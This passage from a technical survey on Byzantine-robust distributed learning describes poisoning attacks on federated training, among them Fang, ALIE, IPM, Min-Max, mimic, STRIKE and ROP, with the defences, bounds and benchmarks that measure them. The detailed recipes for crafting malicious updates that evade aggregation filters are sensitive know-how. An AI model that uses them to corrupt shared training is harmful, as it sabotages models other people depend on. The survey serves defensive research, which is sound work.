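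Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − w′ⱼ),

so that each parameter moves as far as possible against its natural direction. Later work calls this the Fang attack. In the version for Krum, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker takes the current global model, moves every parameter by a distance λ against sⱼ, and looks for the largest λ at which Krum still selects the result. If the search fails, it adds more crafted vectors to support the first.

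Against Krum on MNIST, the attack raised a neural network's error rate from 11% to 75%. Flipping the training labels on the same workers had little effect. Vectors crafted for one rule also harmed models trained with others, to varying degrees, so an attacker can do damage without knowing which rule is in use. The rules' guarantees still hold under the attack, but they describe only how the error scales with the number of workers and data points. They leave out the constant factor, which can be large enough to make a model useless.

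The same work tested a defence for servers that hold validation data. Before aggregating, the server removes the local models that most increase the loss on these data. The defence worked against the version of the attack aimed at the trimmed mean but failed against the version aimed at Krum.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a more general method in 2021, which *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) calls DYN-OPT. The false vector is the honest mean plus γω, where ω is a fixed malicious direction, and the attacker searches for the γ that works best against the aggregation rule in use. For Multi-Krum, this is the largest γ at which the rule still selects all the false vectors, leaving the fewest places for honest ones. For the trimmed mean and the median, it is the γ that moves the output furthest from the honest mean.

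Two variants, Min-Max and Min-Sum, do not require the attacker to know the aggregation rule. Min-Max uses the largest γ that keeps the false vector no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances. Zhang and colleagues list three choices for ω, which can point against the honest mean, against the sign of each of its entries, or against the standard deviations.

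If the deviations are perpendicular, as in the earlier picture, Min-Max allows a false vector at a distance of about σ from the honest mean. If ω points against the standard deviations, the result is ALIE with z = 1. If ω points against the honest mean, and that mean has length σ/2, the false vector is the reversed mean, which is IPM with ε = 1. The search therefore sets z or ε automatically and adjusts it as the gradient and the noise change during training.

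### The same attacks in 2025 and 2026

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives the broadest recent comparison. The table shows test accuracy under each attack, averaged over the defences. The "basic setting" columns are closest to the theory because all workers draw from the same distribution and send an update after every local step. The other columns average over four settings, in two of which the workers draw from different distributions.

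| Attack | MNIST, basic setting | MNIST, all settings | CIFAR-10, basic setting | CIFAR-10, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.1% | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| ALIE | 88.7% | 57.6% | 74.4% | 70.1% |
| IPM | 67.3% | 56.4% | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| Fang | 67.6% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 60.3% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 87.9% | 57.3% | 66.8% | 65.7% |

ALIE reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 0.3 points in the basic setting, whereas in 2019 every robust rule lost at least 45% of its accuracy under the attack. Much of the difference probably comes from the small z that Zhang and colleagues blamed. For the 2019 MNIST test, the benchmark's formula would give a z of 0.36, about a quarter of the value that Baruch and colleagues used. The benchmark also trained a much stronger model, ResNet-18. The result is therefore weak evidence that modern defences or models resist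 ALIE.

On CIFAR-10, Min-Max and Min-Sum, which tune their strength automatically, did more damage than ALIE. The Fang attack did the most damage, which fits its design, since it evades Krum's distance test and pushes against the direction of training. On MNIST in the basic setting, however, IPM was just as effective as the Fang attack, although it requires no search.

The large gap between the two MNIST columns comes mostly from workers having different data. Their honest vectors are further apart, so a malicious vector can deviate more without being detected. Attacks such as mimic and STRIKE exploit the differences between honest workers directly.

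Li, Liu and Yi (2026) report a better result for the defender in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*. They trained a logistic regression model with 20 workers, 8 of them Byzantine, under ALIE, IPM, sign flipping and label flipping. The server used the coordinate-wise median or an approximate geometric median, both of which ALIE and IPM can mislead. Training converged quickly under all four attacks when honest workers smoothed their gradients over time with two successive running averages. Byz-VR-MARINA, which lacks this smoothing, also converged quickly but fluctuated strongly under attack.

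This test is easier than training a neural network because logistic regression has no poor local minima or saddle points where an attacker could trap the model. But 40% of the workers were Byzantine, which is a high share, and the server used old aggregation rules. The improvement came from the honest workers, whose smoothed vectors had a smaller spread, leaving false vectors less room to hide.

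## Small errors that add up over many steps, and worker momentum

A false vector that stays within the spread of the honest workers' vectors can move the aggregate only slightly in one step. In the nine-worker ALIE example, the two Byzantine workers left the median 0.3 below the honest mean. If the loss is nearly flat along that parameter and the learning rate η is 0.01, this error moves the parameter by 0.003 in one step. If the error repeats in the same direction for 10,000 steps, it moves the parameter by 30. An error of the same size whose sign changed at random would typically move it by about 0.3 over those steps, because random errors grow only with the square root of the number of steps.

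Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested how much of ALIE's strength comes from this accumulation. They trained on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, under both ordinary ALIE and a version that reversed the sign of its shift at every step. Ordinary ALIE did serious damage, but training converged normally under the alternating version, even though each false vector was just as far from the honest mean. ALIE's shifts accumulate because the honest standard deviations, which determine their direction, change slowly. Over 6,250 steps, the cosine similarity between one step's shift and the next averaged 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

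The repetition also makes the attack detectable. If a worker's messages are 0.5σ too low in some entry, a single message is almost no evidence of an attack. After 100 steps the worker's total is 50σ too low, while the totals of honest workers differ by only about 10σ. A server can use this difference only if it records which worker sent each message.

### Why rules without memory cannot recover

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server with no record of each worker's past vectors cannot remove the error, however long it trains. For a loss with curvature μ, the remaining loss is at least of order δσ²/μ. This bound covers every method whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the workers' vectors within each step, including Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the medians.

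The proof constructs two training problems that look the same to the server. Suppose there are 200 workers, σ = 1 and μ = 1.

In the first problem, all workers are honest and the loss is x²/2 − 0.2x, which is lowest at x = 0.2. Each worker reports x − 5 with probability 4% and x otherwise. The average report is x − 0.2, the true gradient, and its variance across workers is 0.96. In a typical step, about eight workers report x − 5.

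In the second problem, the loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0, and 48 of the workers are Byzantine. The honest workers all report exactly x. At each step, the attacker randomly samples the number of workers that would have reported x − 5 in the first problem, and has that many Byzantine workers report x − 5.

The server therefore receives the same mixture of values in both cases. A method that ignores which worker sent each value must produce the same x, which is at least 0.1 away from one of the two minima. The expected remaining loss is at least 0.005 in one of the problems, and more steps do not help because the two cases never become distinguishable. The formal proof requires about 41 Byzantine workers for a run of 10,000 steps, so that the attacker is more likely than not to have enough of them at every step. The theorem does not cover fewer Byzantine workers, though ALIE harms training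 in that case too.

Recording each worker's messages lets us quickly tell the two problems apart. In the first, every worker reports x − 5 about 4% of the time, while in the second, 152 workers never report it and the other 48 do so about 17% of the time. If the attacker could control different workers at every step, the record would not help, which is why convergence is then impossible.

### Filters that remember each worker

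Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li had already built a filter of this kind in 2018, for convex losses. It adds up each worker's gradients over the whole run and excludes workers whose totals stray further than honest workers' sampling noise would explain. Two years later, a group that included all three showed how to defeat it when training a neural network.

Their attacker first runs ordinary SGD to measure how far an honest worker's total strays by the end of training. It then uses up that whole allowance in five consecutive epochs and behaves honestly in all the others. In the test, four of ten workers sent their gradients multiplied by −5 during those five epochs. The expected average was (6 − 4 × 5)/10 = −1.4 times the true gradient, so each step went uphill and was 40% longer than normal. The filter did not catch the attackers, and the damage depended on when they started:

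| First epoch of the attack | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 or earlier | the weights diverged within one epoch |
| 80 to 115, after the first cut in the learning rate | accuracy fell to 10% within one epoch, and training diverged within three |
| 120 to 155, after the second cut | accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40% |

This defense is weaker on long runs because the deviation it allows grows with the number of steps. With independent noise of size σ per step, an honest worker's total strays by about σ√T, which is 265σ over 70,000 steps. An attacker that behaves well for most of the run can use all of that deviation in a short burst. If the server counts only the last 500 steps, the limit is about 22σ, and earlier good behavior does not raise it.

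SafeguardSGD, the replacement by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, uses such windows. For each worker, the server keeps one sum over a short window and another over a longer one (one and six epochs in the experiments). It picks a reference worker whose sum is close to those of more than half of the workers, and excludes any worker whose sum is too far from the reference in either window. It then takes the plain average of the remaining gradients. The sums restart at fixed intervals, so an attack that spans a restart can use the allowed deviation at most twice. The longer window is needed only to prove that training escapes saddle points; one window is enough for reaching a stationary point.

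An attacker can still send false vectors that stay below the threshold. Their total effect over a window of T steps is of order δ√T rather than δT, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average error per step shrinks as the window grows.

The experiments used a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10, again with four Byzantine workers out of ten. SGD with only the honest workers' gradients reached 91.7%.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
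|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, shift of 0.3σ | 91.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| Reversed gradient | 92.1% | 59.7% | 22.0% |
| Gradient × −0.6 | 89.3% | 23.1% | 21.4% |
| Gradient × −0.7 | 92.1% | 20.0% | 21.6% |

Under ALIE, SafeguardSGD identified all four attackers within 150 steps. At step 100, the gradient sums of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a Byzantine worker were at least 12.5 apart. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks against their own method. Attackers who scaled their gradients by −0.6 just avoided exclusion, so the server averaged all ten gradients and took a step about 36% as large as the honest one. With −0.7, SafeguardSGD caught some of the attackers and lost nothing.

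The comparison somewhat overstates SafeguardSGD's advantage, since the version of the geometric median in these tests returned a single worker's vector and so wasted most of the honest gradients. Under the reversed gradients, even plain averaging reached 81.4%. Permanently banning workers is also risky if the server makes a mistake, as Karimireddy and colleagues object. The server could instead readmit everyone at intervals, but the results then depend on how often it does so.

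### Worker momentum

Worker momentum uses the past without judging anyone. At each step, honest worker i updates the running average that it sends:

mᵢ ← α gᵢ + (1 − α) mᵢ.

Here α = 1 − β is the weight on the new gradient. The server applies a robust rule to the averages and moves the model by −η times the result.

If the noise in successive gradients is independent, the gradient from k steps ago contributes a variance of α²(1 − α)²ᵏσ². Adding up these contributions gives

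α²σ² (1 + (1 − α)² + (1 − α)⁴ + …) = σ² α/(2 − α).

Worker momentum therefore multiplies the standard deviation by √(α/(2 − α)), which is 0.23 for α = 0.1 and 0.07 for α = 0.01, but leaves a constant bias unchanged. A false vector that could hide among raw gradients now stands out, so the attacker has to reduce its shift by the same factor.

In the nine-worker example, the honest mean was 0.2 and the two false values of −0.24 pulled the median down to −0.1, which sent the step uphill. With α = 0.1 and a true gradient that changes little over the averaging period, the honest values move to 0.23 of their former distance from the mean. The attacker, still half a standard deviation below the mean, now sends about 0.10. In order, the nine values are

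−0.12, 0.02, 0.10, 0.10, 0.13, 0.20, 0.27, 0.38, 0.52.

The median is 0.13, so the step goes downhill again, at about two-thirds of the length it would have without the attack. The attack still slows training somewhat, and it can still reverse the step, but only when the true gradient is below 0.07, compared with 0.3 before.

The price of the averaging is that old gradients belong to old models. A smaller α averages over more steps, during which the model has moved and its gradient has changed, so the average lags behind. The lag is harmless if the model moves slowly enough, which is why the theory ties the two settings together, with α = 8Lη. The variance of the workers' messages is then proportional to η. A robust rule adds a squared error of order δ times that variance, and the earlier bound for SGD becomes, up to constants,

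average of E‖∇f‖² ≲ Δ/(ηT) + ηLσ²(1/n + δ).

Without worker momentum, the δ part would be a fixed δσ² that no choice of η could reduce. Now it shrinks with the step size like ordinary noise, and the best η, of order 1/√T, gives a rate of order

σ/√(nT) + σ√(δ/T).

The first term is the usual rate of distributed SGD. The second is the error the attack adds, which depends on δ but not on n. With σ = 1, T = 10,000 and 100 workers, a tenth of them Byzantine, the terms are 0.001 and 0.0032, ignoring constants. Quadrupling the number of steps halves both terms, so the error no longer levels off above zero when all workers draw from the same data.

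The terms are equal at δ = 1/n, when one worker is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that an operator who expects very few attackers can keep the usual settings, but should use a smaller learning rate and a smaller α as the Byzantine fraction grows. They also prove a faster rate, of order T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), for a variant that corrects the average for the movement of the model.

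The number of steps needed scales with δ² + 1/n for SafeguardSGD and with δ + 1/n for worker momentum, where δ is the Byzantine fraction and n is the number of workers. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, these factors are 0.08 and 0.24. SafeguardSGD's result assumes that the noise in each gradient is bounded, or at least that large deviations are extremely rare, while worker momentum needs only a finite variance.

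Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the guarantee to several robust rules, including the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, for any Byzantine minority. Their proof uses the fact that the honest workers' averages move closer together during training. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, worker momentum combined with a robust rule worked well under four attacks, but either one alone did poorly against some of them. This is consistent with the theory, since averaging over time does not limit how long a vector a Byzantine worker can send.

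### Why momentum at the server does not help

Most training code applies momentum at the server, after aggregation, rather than at each worker. With plain averaging, both placements give identical updates because averaging over workers and over time can be done in either order. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, pointed out that this equivalence no longer holds with robust aggregation rules.

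If the median is −0.1 at every step of the nine-worker example, the server's running average also settles at −0.1, while worker momentum produces +0.13. The server averages the rule's errors after they have occurred, and these errors all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. With α = 0.1, an error that enters at one step also still has 35% of its initial effect on the update ten steps later. The limit on memoryless rules applies to server momentum too, because it uses only past aggregates, which would not change if the workers were shuffled within each step.

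El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the effect of worker momentum through the variance-norm ratio, which is the variance of an honest message divided by the squared length of its mean. The original guarantees for Krum, the median and Bulyan hold only when this ratio is small. If the expected gradient stays constant, worker momentum with β = 0.9 divides the ratio by 19.

The benefit of momentum depends on the gradient keeping its direction. If the true gradient reversed at every step, averaging would cancel the signal faster than the noise, and momentum would multiply the noise-to-signal ratio by 19. Real training lies between these extremes. In the experiments, successive gradients agreed for the first dozens of steps, then fluctuated between agreeing and disagreeing. A lower learning rate keeps the path straighter, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend setting the momentum coefficient β as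 high and the learning rate η as low as possible without harming training when there is no attack.

In one study, 440 models were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the ALIE and IPM attacks, with Multi-Krum, the median and Bulyan as aggregation rules. Moving momentum from the server to the workers raised the best accuracy by 5 to 50 percentage points, except with Multi-Krum against IPM when nearly half the workers were Byzantine. On MNIST with 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, ALIE reduced the best accuracy by about 15 points with momentum at the server, but by 1 point with Bulyan and momentum at the workers.

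The same runs also showed that the older theory's assumptions rarely held in practice. In 394 of 400 runs under attack, the honest gradients never met Krum's variance condition, and in the other six they met it in at most 4 of 3,000 steps. The measured ratio was often ten to a hundred times larger than the condition allows. The older guarantees therefore did not cover the improvement seen in these runs. Later analyses, which do not need the condition, explained it.

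### Clipping around the previous update

Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with an aggregation rule called centred clipping. The server subtracts its previous aggregate v from each worker's message, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average of the resulting differences to v. In the nine-worker example with momentum, let v = 0.2 and τ = 0.3. Even if both Byzantine workers send −1,000, each message counts as −0.1, and the output is 0.13.

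In tests with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, centred clipping with worker momentum gave the best accuracy in almost all settings, and under ALIE and IPM it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Without worker momentum, centred clipping also lost much accuracy to ALIE. Centred clipping uses its own past output but keeps no record of individual workers, so the limit on memoryless rules applies to it too.

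Özfatura and colleagues argue that the good results gave a false sense of security because the attacks in those tests were built around the wrong point. ALIE and IPM start from the current honest mean, while the rule clips around the previous aggregate v. Suppose the honest mean is at a distance of 3 from v and the attack adds a shift of 1 at right angles to that difference. The false vector is then about 3.2 from v. With τ = 1, the rule scales the whole difference down to length 1, which leaves only 0.32 of the harmful shift. An attacker that starts from v can use the full shift of 1 without being clipped.

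An attacker can easily compute the server's last aggregate, v. The server sends out the new model at every step, and the change from the previous model, divided by the learning rate, is v up to its sign. The relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP) attack adds a shift perpendicular to v, or to a mixture of v and the honest mean. Momentum helps the attacker because it makes the aggregate change slowly, so the perpendicular direction also changes slowly and the shifts add up. Momentum has the same effect on ALIE, whose successive shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with β = 0.99.

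An angle-based test would not catch ROP either. With β = 0.9 and τ = 1, the false vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the previous aggregate, compared with 0.07 for the honest mean, so the honest update looked like the outlier. Özfatura and colleagues report that ROP reduced accuracy by up to 33% in image classification and also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

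ROP is consistent with the convergence theorem because it exploits error that the theorem allows. For centred clipping, the squared error can be up to 4,000δ times the spread among honest workers when the Byzantine fraction δ is at most a tenth. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that the proof needs an estimate of σ in advance, which an operator rarely has. To keep the attacker from predicting the reference point, Özfatura and colleagues clip the workers' vectors in successive groups, each around the result of the previous group.

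### Larger batches

A bigger mini-batch also reduces the noise, and it avoids the lag because all its gradients are computed at the current model. But to reduce the noise as much as worker momentum does with α = 0.1, each worker would need a batch 19 times as large. If the total number of gradient computations is fixed, training would then make 1/19 as many updates.

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out the best compromise for SGD that already uses worker momentum. With C gradient computations by honest workers in total and B examples per batch, the number of steps is T = C/(Bn(1 − δ)). Part of the bound depends only on the product TB, so the batch size does not affect it. Another part, 32LΔ/T, grows with B because there are fewer steps. The remaining part is proportional to √(δ/B) and exists only under attack. Minimising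 the sum gives

B* ∝ [cδ(1 + cδn) / (n(1 − δ))]^(1/3) σ^(4/3) C^(1/3),

where c is the constant of the robust rule. With 25 workers and c = 1, going from one Byzantine worker to five multiplies the best batch size by 2.6, and going from five to ten multiplies it by another 1.7. An eightfold computing budget doubles it.

The formula minimises an upper bound, so its trend is more reliable than its values. Without an attack, it gives a best batch size of zero, which means only that larger batches do not lower the bound. Yang and colleagues confirmed the trend in experiments but found that large batches reduce accuracy even without an attacker. To limit this drop, they divide the aggregated momentum by its length, so that every step has length η. They report that this made little difference when workers merely sent corrupted gradients but helped against deliberately designed attacks.

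### Heavy-tailed noise

All these ways of shrinking the noise rely on averages settling quickly, but averages of gradient noise do not always do so. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that heavy-tailed noise, in which very large deviations are fairly common, is widespread in deep learning. The main analysis of SafeguardSGD assumes bounded noise, which excludes even normally distributed noise.

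Worker momentum helps with some gradient distributions that Krum and the median handle badly. Suppose the true gradient is zero and every honest worker reports +1 or −1 with equal probability. With an odd number of workers, Krum and the median always return +1 or −1, even if no worker is Byzantine, and adding workers does not change that. If each worker averages its gradients over time with α = 0.1, the messages have a standard deviation of 0.23 around zero, and the median falls close to zero.

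Momentum reduces noise less when the variance is infinite. For symmetric stable noise, a standard model of heavy tails, with a tail exponent of 1.5, averaging with α = 0.1 reduces the typical deviation to 0.36 times its original size instead of 0.23. Reaching 0.23 would take α ≈ 0.027, so each worker would have to average over roughly 37 gradients instead of ten, which would lengthen the lag. The rate σ/√(nT) + σ√(δ/T) no longer applies, because σ is infinite. Heavy tails also raised the error floor in the 2026 simulations of sparse softmax regression.

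## Attacks when honest workers hold different data

Worker momentum and larger batches reduce the random noise in an honest worker's gradient, but not the offset from the honest workers' average that is caused by the worker's own data. For example, if a phone holds mostly photographs of cats, one entry of its gradient may be 1 above that average, and the offset stays at 1 no matter how many steps the phone averages over. The heterogeneity ζ² measures these offsets as the average squared distance of the honest workers' true gradients from their mean.

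An operator who owns the training data can bring ζ² close to zero by shuffling the data before distributing them. In federated learning the data stay on the devices, so an attacker can hide among the differences between honest workers throughout training.

### A floor that no algorithm can remove

Ten workers train a single parameter x. Eight have the loss x²/2, two have the loss (x − 1)²/2, and all compute exact gradients. If all ten are honest, their average loss is lowest at x = 0.2. If the two are Byzantine and only pretend to have the loss (x − 1)²/2, the honest workers' average loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0.

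In both cases, the server receives x from the same eight workers and x − 1 from the same two at every step. With noisy gradients, a record of each worker's messages could expose the attackers, but here the records are identical too, so any deterministic algorithm returns the same x in both cases. That x is at least 0.1 from one of the two minima, 0 and 0.2, so in one of the cases the gradient at the output has magnitude at least 0.1 and the remaining loss is at least 0.005. Choosing x at random does not help on average, because the distances from any x to the two minima add up to at least 0.2.

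Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a general lower bound. They shift the gradients of a fraction δ of the workers by a constant s. With curvature μ, the optimum moves by δs/μ and the heterogeneity is δ(1 − δ)s². The same reasoning then gives, in one of the two cases,

‖∇f‖² ≥ δ²s²/4 ≥ δζ²/4.

The theorem covers smooth losses with curvature at least μ and assumes that heterogeneity is at most ζ² at every x. It shows that, for any algorithm that learns about the data only from the workers, there is a problem of this kind on which the squared gradient norm stays of order δζ² and the loss stays above its minimum by order δζ²/μ, however many steps the algorithm takes. With ζ = 1 and a fifth of the workers Byzantine, no such algorithm can guarantee a gradient norm below about 0.22. A robust rule with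 worker momentum achieves an error of this order, so only the constant can be improved. The theorem does not cover a server with representative data of its own, which could check whether the two unusual workers are plausible.

The floor also depends on how heterogeneity is bounded. Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, assume that every honest worker's gradient lies within ζmax of the mean, and prove that the best achievable floor is then of order δ²ζmax². This is lower than δζ² if δ is below (ζ/ζmax)². They measured ζmax/ζ at roughly 1 to 3 for several networks, and at a ratio of 3 their floor is lower when fewer than a ninth of the workers are Byzantine. Their method, Momentum Screening, keeps a worker's momentum only if at least half of all the messages lie within a distance τ of it, and averages the momenta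 it keeps. The operator does not need to know b, but would have to estimate ζmax, because τ must be proportional to it.

### Why fewer than half can be too many

A fixed limit on the heterogeneity fails even for simple linear regression. Suppose one worker's loss is x²/2 and another's is constant, because its only data point has an input of zero. Their gradients are x and 0, so their average squared distance from the mean is x²/4, which grows without limit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow the differences to grow with the gradient:

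average squared distance from the mean ≤ ζ² + B²‖∇f‖².

In the two-worker example, the mean gradient is x/2, so the condition holds with ζ = 0 and B = 1. Under this condition, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error once

b/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

This threshold is the breakdown point. It equals one half only if B = 0.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Of ten workers, three have the loss x²/2, three have (x − z)²/2, and four have a constant loss and therefore send zeros. One of the two groups of three is Byzantine, and the zeros don't help the server tell which, although only 30% of the workers are Byzantine. The honest gradients satisfy the condition with ζ = 0 and B² = 4/3, which puts the breakdown point at exactly 0.3. This holds for any z, so the attacker can make the error arbitrarily large. The published proof gives the four workers' losses a slight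 curvature because the theorem assumes that the average honest loss is smooth and has a minimum curvature. The theorem also assumes ζ > 0.

Below the breakdown point, the corresponding floor is

‖∇f‖² ≥ (ζ²/4) × b/(n − (2 + B²)b).

For 20 workers, it takes these values, as multiples of ζ²:

| Byzantine workers | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.094 |
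| 4 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.125 | no limit |

Allouah and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST with logistic regression. Each of ten honest workers held a single class, and between one and nine Byzantine workers reversed their gradients. Training with the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, even though the server first applied nearest-neighbour mixing, which makes the vectors more alike. The formula gives a limit of one quarter when B² = 2. Because B is hard to measure precisely, the experiment is stronger evidence that the limit is below one half than that the formula is correct.

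Proven guarantees cover only cases well below the breakdown point. Gradient descent with a robust rule converges to a squared gradient norm of at most κζ²/(1 − κB²) if κB² < 1, where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. For the trimmed mean with ten of 100 workers Byzantine, the best known bound is κ ≤ 0.84, so the guarantee requires B² below about 1.2, whereas the impossibility result applies only when B² ≥ 8. The factor 1 − κB² also slows convergence, doubling the number of steps in the bound when κB² = 0.5. It is an open question whether every robust method must have this slowdown.

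### The mimic attack

Robust rules such as Krum and the median follow the majority, so they can fail when workers hold different data, even if every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on an imbalanced version of MNIST, in which the most common class had 500 times as many examples as the rarest, and gave each worker a slice of the data sorted by label. Without any attacker, averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the median. The models trained with these robust rules had learned little beyond the two or three most common classes. Larger batches fix a similar failure when workers draw from the same data, but here they only make each worker's gradient a more accurate estimate for its own slice.

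In the mimic attack, all the Byzantine workers copy the messages of one honest worker. Suppose four honest workers send +1 and four send −1, so the honest mean is 0. If two Byzantine workers copy one of the +1 workers, the median is +1, while the plain mean is 0.2. Since they copy the same worker throughout training, the error is always biased toward that worker's data. To choose this worker, the attacker must see the honest messages. It spends about one epoch finding the direction in which they differ most, then picks the worker furthest along it. A rule that filters vectors by their values cannot reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

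Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on a balanced version of MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The table shows accuracy after 600 steps without momentum.

| Rule | Workers have similar data | Workers have different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

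Plain averaging does best because the attack only gives one worker's honest gradient too much weight.

### STRIKE

STRIKE exploits a group of honest workers, unlike the mimic attack, which exploits only one. In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted honest gradients from 100 workers with different CIFAR-10 data and found that many of them formed a dense cluster some distance from the mean. Robust rules tend to treat gradients in dense clusters as honest.

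Suppose eight honest workers send 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 3 and 4, and two more workers are Byzantine. The honest mean is 1 and the honest median is 0.25. STRIKE first selects the n − 2b honest vectors furthest in the direction from the mean to the median, which here are the six smallest values. It then places the false vectors on the side of this group facing away from the honest mean, where their distance to the furthest member equals the largest distance between any two members. Here, both false values are 0.

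The group and the false vectors together make up n − b vectors, the number assumed to be honest, so the values 3 and 4 look like the false ones. The trimmed mean removes them and returns 0.17. The attack only partly explains this low result, since the trimmed mean of the eight honest values alone would be 0.23. Plain averaging over all ten values returns 0.8.

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with sign flipping, ALIE, IPM, Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic. In each cell, the first number is the model's accuracy under the most damaging of these six attacks and the second is its accuracy under STRIKE. DnC is a filtering defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and ImageNet-12 is a subset of the ImageNet photographs.

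| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6%, 42.9% | 52.7%, 27.2% | 62.1%, 22.1% |
| Median | 49.2%, 48.3% | 51.4%, 43.0% | 58.4%, 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.6%, 52.9% | 59.7%, 43.3% | 66.2%, 39.4% |
| DnC | 60.8%, 59.2% | 59.8%, 53.4% | 75.4%, 17.6% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. STRIKE is much stronger on the other two data sets, which Liu and colleagues suspect have more skewed gradients, although they did not measure this directly. Its lead over the other attacks also narrowed as they made the workers' data more alike. The mimic attack was weak on FEMNIST, where accuracy stayed between 74% and 84% under all the defences they tested, so its success on MNIST probably depended heavily on the extreme split by label.

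### Bucketing, mixing and clipping

The spread of the honest vectors limits every robust rule, so a server can try to reduce it before aggregating. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server randomly divides the workers into groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. This divides the honest variance by s, but one Byzantine worker can corrupt a whole group. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine, groups of two give 13 averages, of which up to five could be corrupted. Groups of three give only nine averages, and up to five could still be corrupted, which is a majority.

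With s = 2, bucketing raised accuracy under the mimic attack from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median and from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median. On the imbalanced data without attackers, bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%.

How much bucketing helps depends on the random pairing. In the mimic example with six values of +1 and four of −1, the median of the pair averages is 0, the correct answer, about 95% of the time. In the other 5% of steps, every pair contains two equal values and the median is still +1. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues object that such steps give attackers their best opportunity, and that bucketing therefore cannot guarantee any reduction in heterogeneity in the worst case.

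Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, uses no randomness. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − b vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the same example, each +1 becomes 0.5 and each −1 becomes 0, so the median is 0.5 at every step. That is worse than bucketing's typical result here, but the guarantee holds for any false vectors. In their training experiments, mixing consistently gave a lower aggregation error than bucketing.

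Mixing mainly helps rules whose error does not shrink as the number of attackers falls. For the median with one Byzantine worker among 100, it lowers the upper bound on κ from 4.08 to 0.16. The trimmed mean already has a bound of 0.06, so mixing gives it no theoretical gain. Under the STRIKE attack on ImageNet-12, mixing lowered accuracy to 39.6% for the median, 40.4% for the geometric median and 38.9% for DnC, probably because it pulls outlying honest vectors towards the dense cluster that contains the false ones.

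A third approach is to shorten long vectors before aggregating, but a fixed length limit is fragile. In tests on MNIST in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), the best limit changed with the heterogeneity, and a limit of 2 that worked against sign flipping failed under label flipping. Their method, Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), sets the limit from the vectors themselves by shortening the k longest to the length of the next longest, where k is 2b(n − b)/n, rounded down. With n = 15 workers, b = 3 of them Byzantine, it shortens four.

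The ARC experiments used CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, one of them Byzantine, and applied mixing in every run under attack. The table is based on the best accuracy reached in each run and shows the lowest of these across five attacks.

| Setting | Different data | Very different data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain mean | 76.5% | 70% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 40.7% |
| Trimmed mean with ARC | 67.8% | 60.5% |
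| Geometric median | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Geometric median with ARC | 67.0% | 60.0% |

ARC recovers much of the loss, but a single attacker still causes a drop of about nine points. The worst-case theory does not predict the improvement, because adding ARC raises the proven bound on κ by 2b/(n − 2b).

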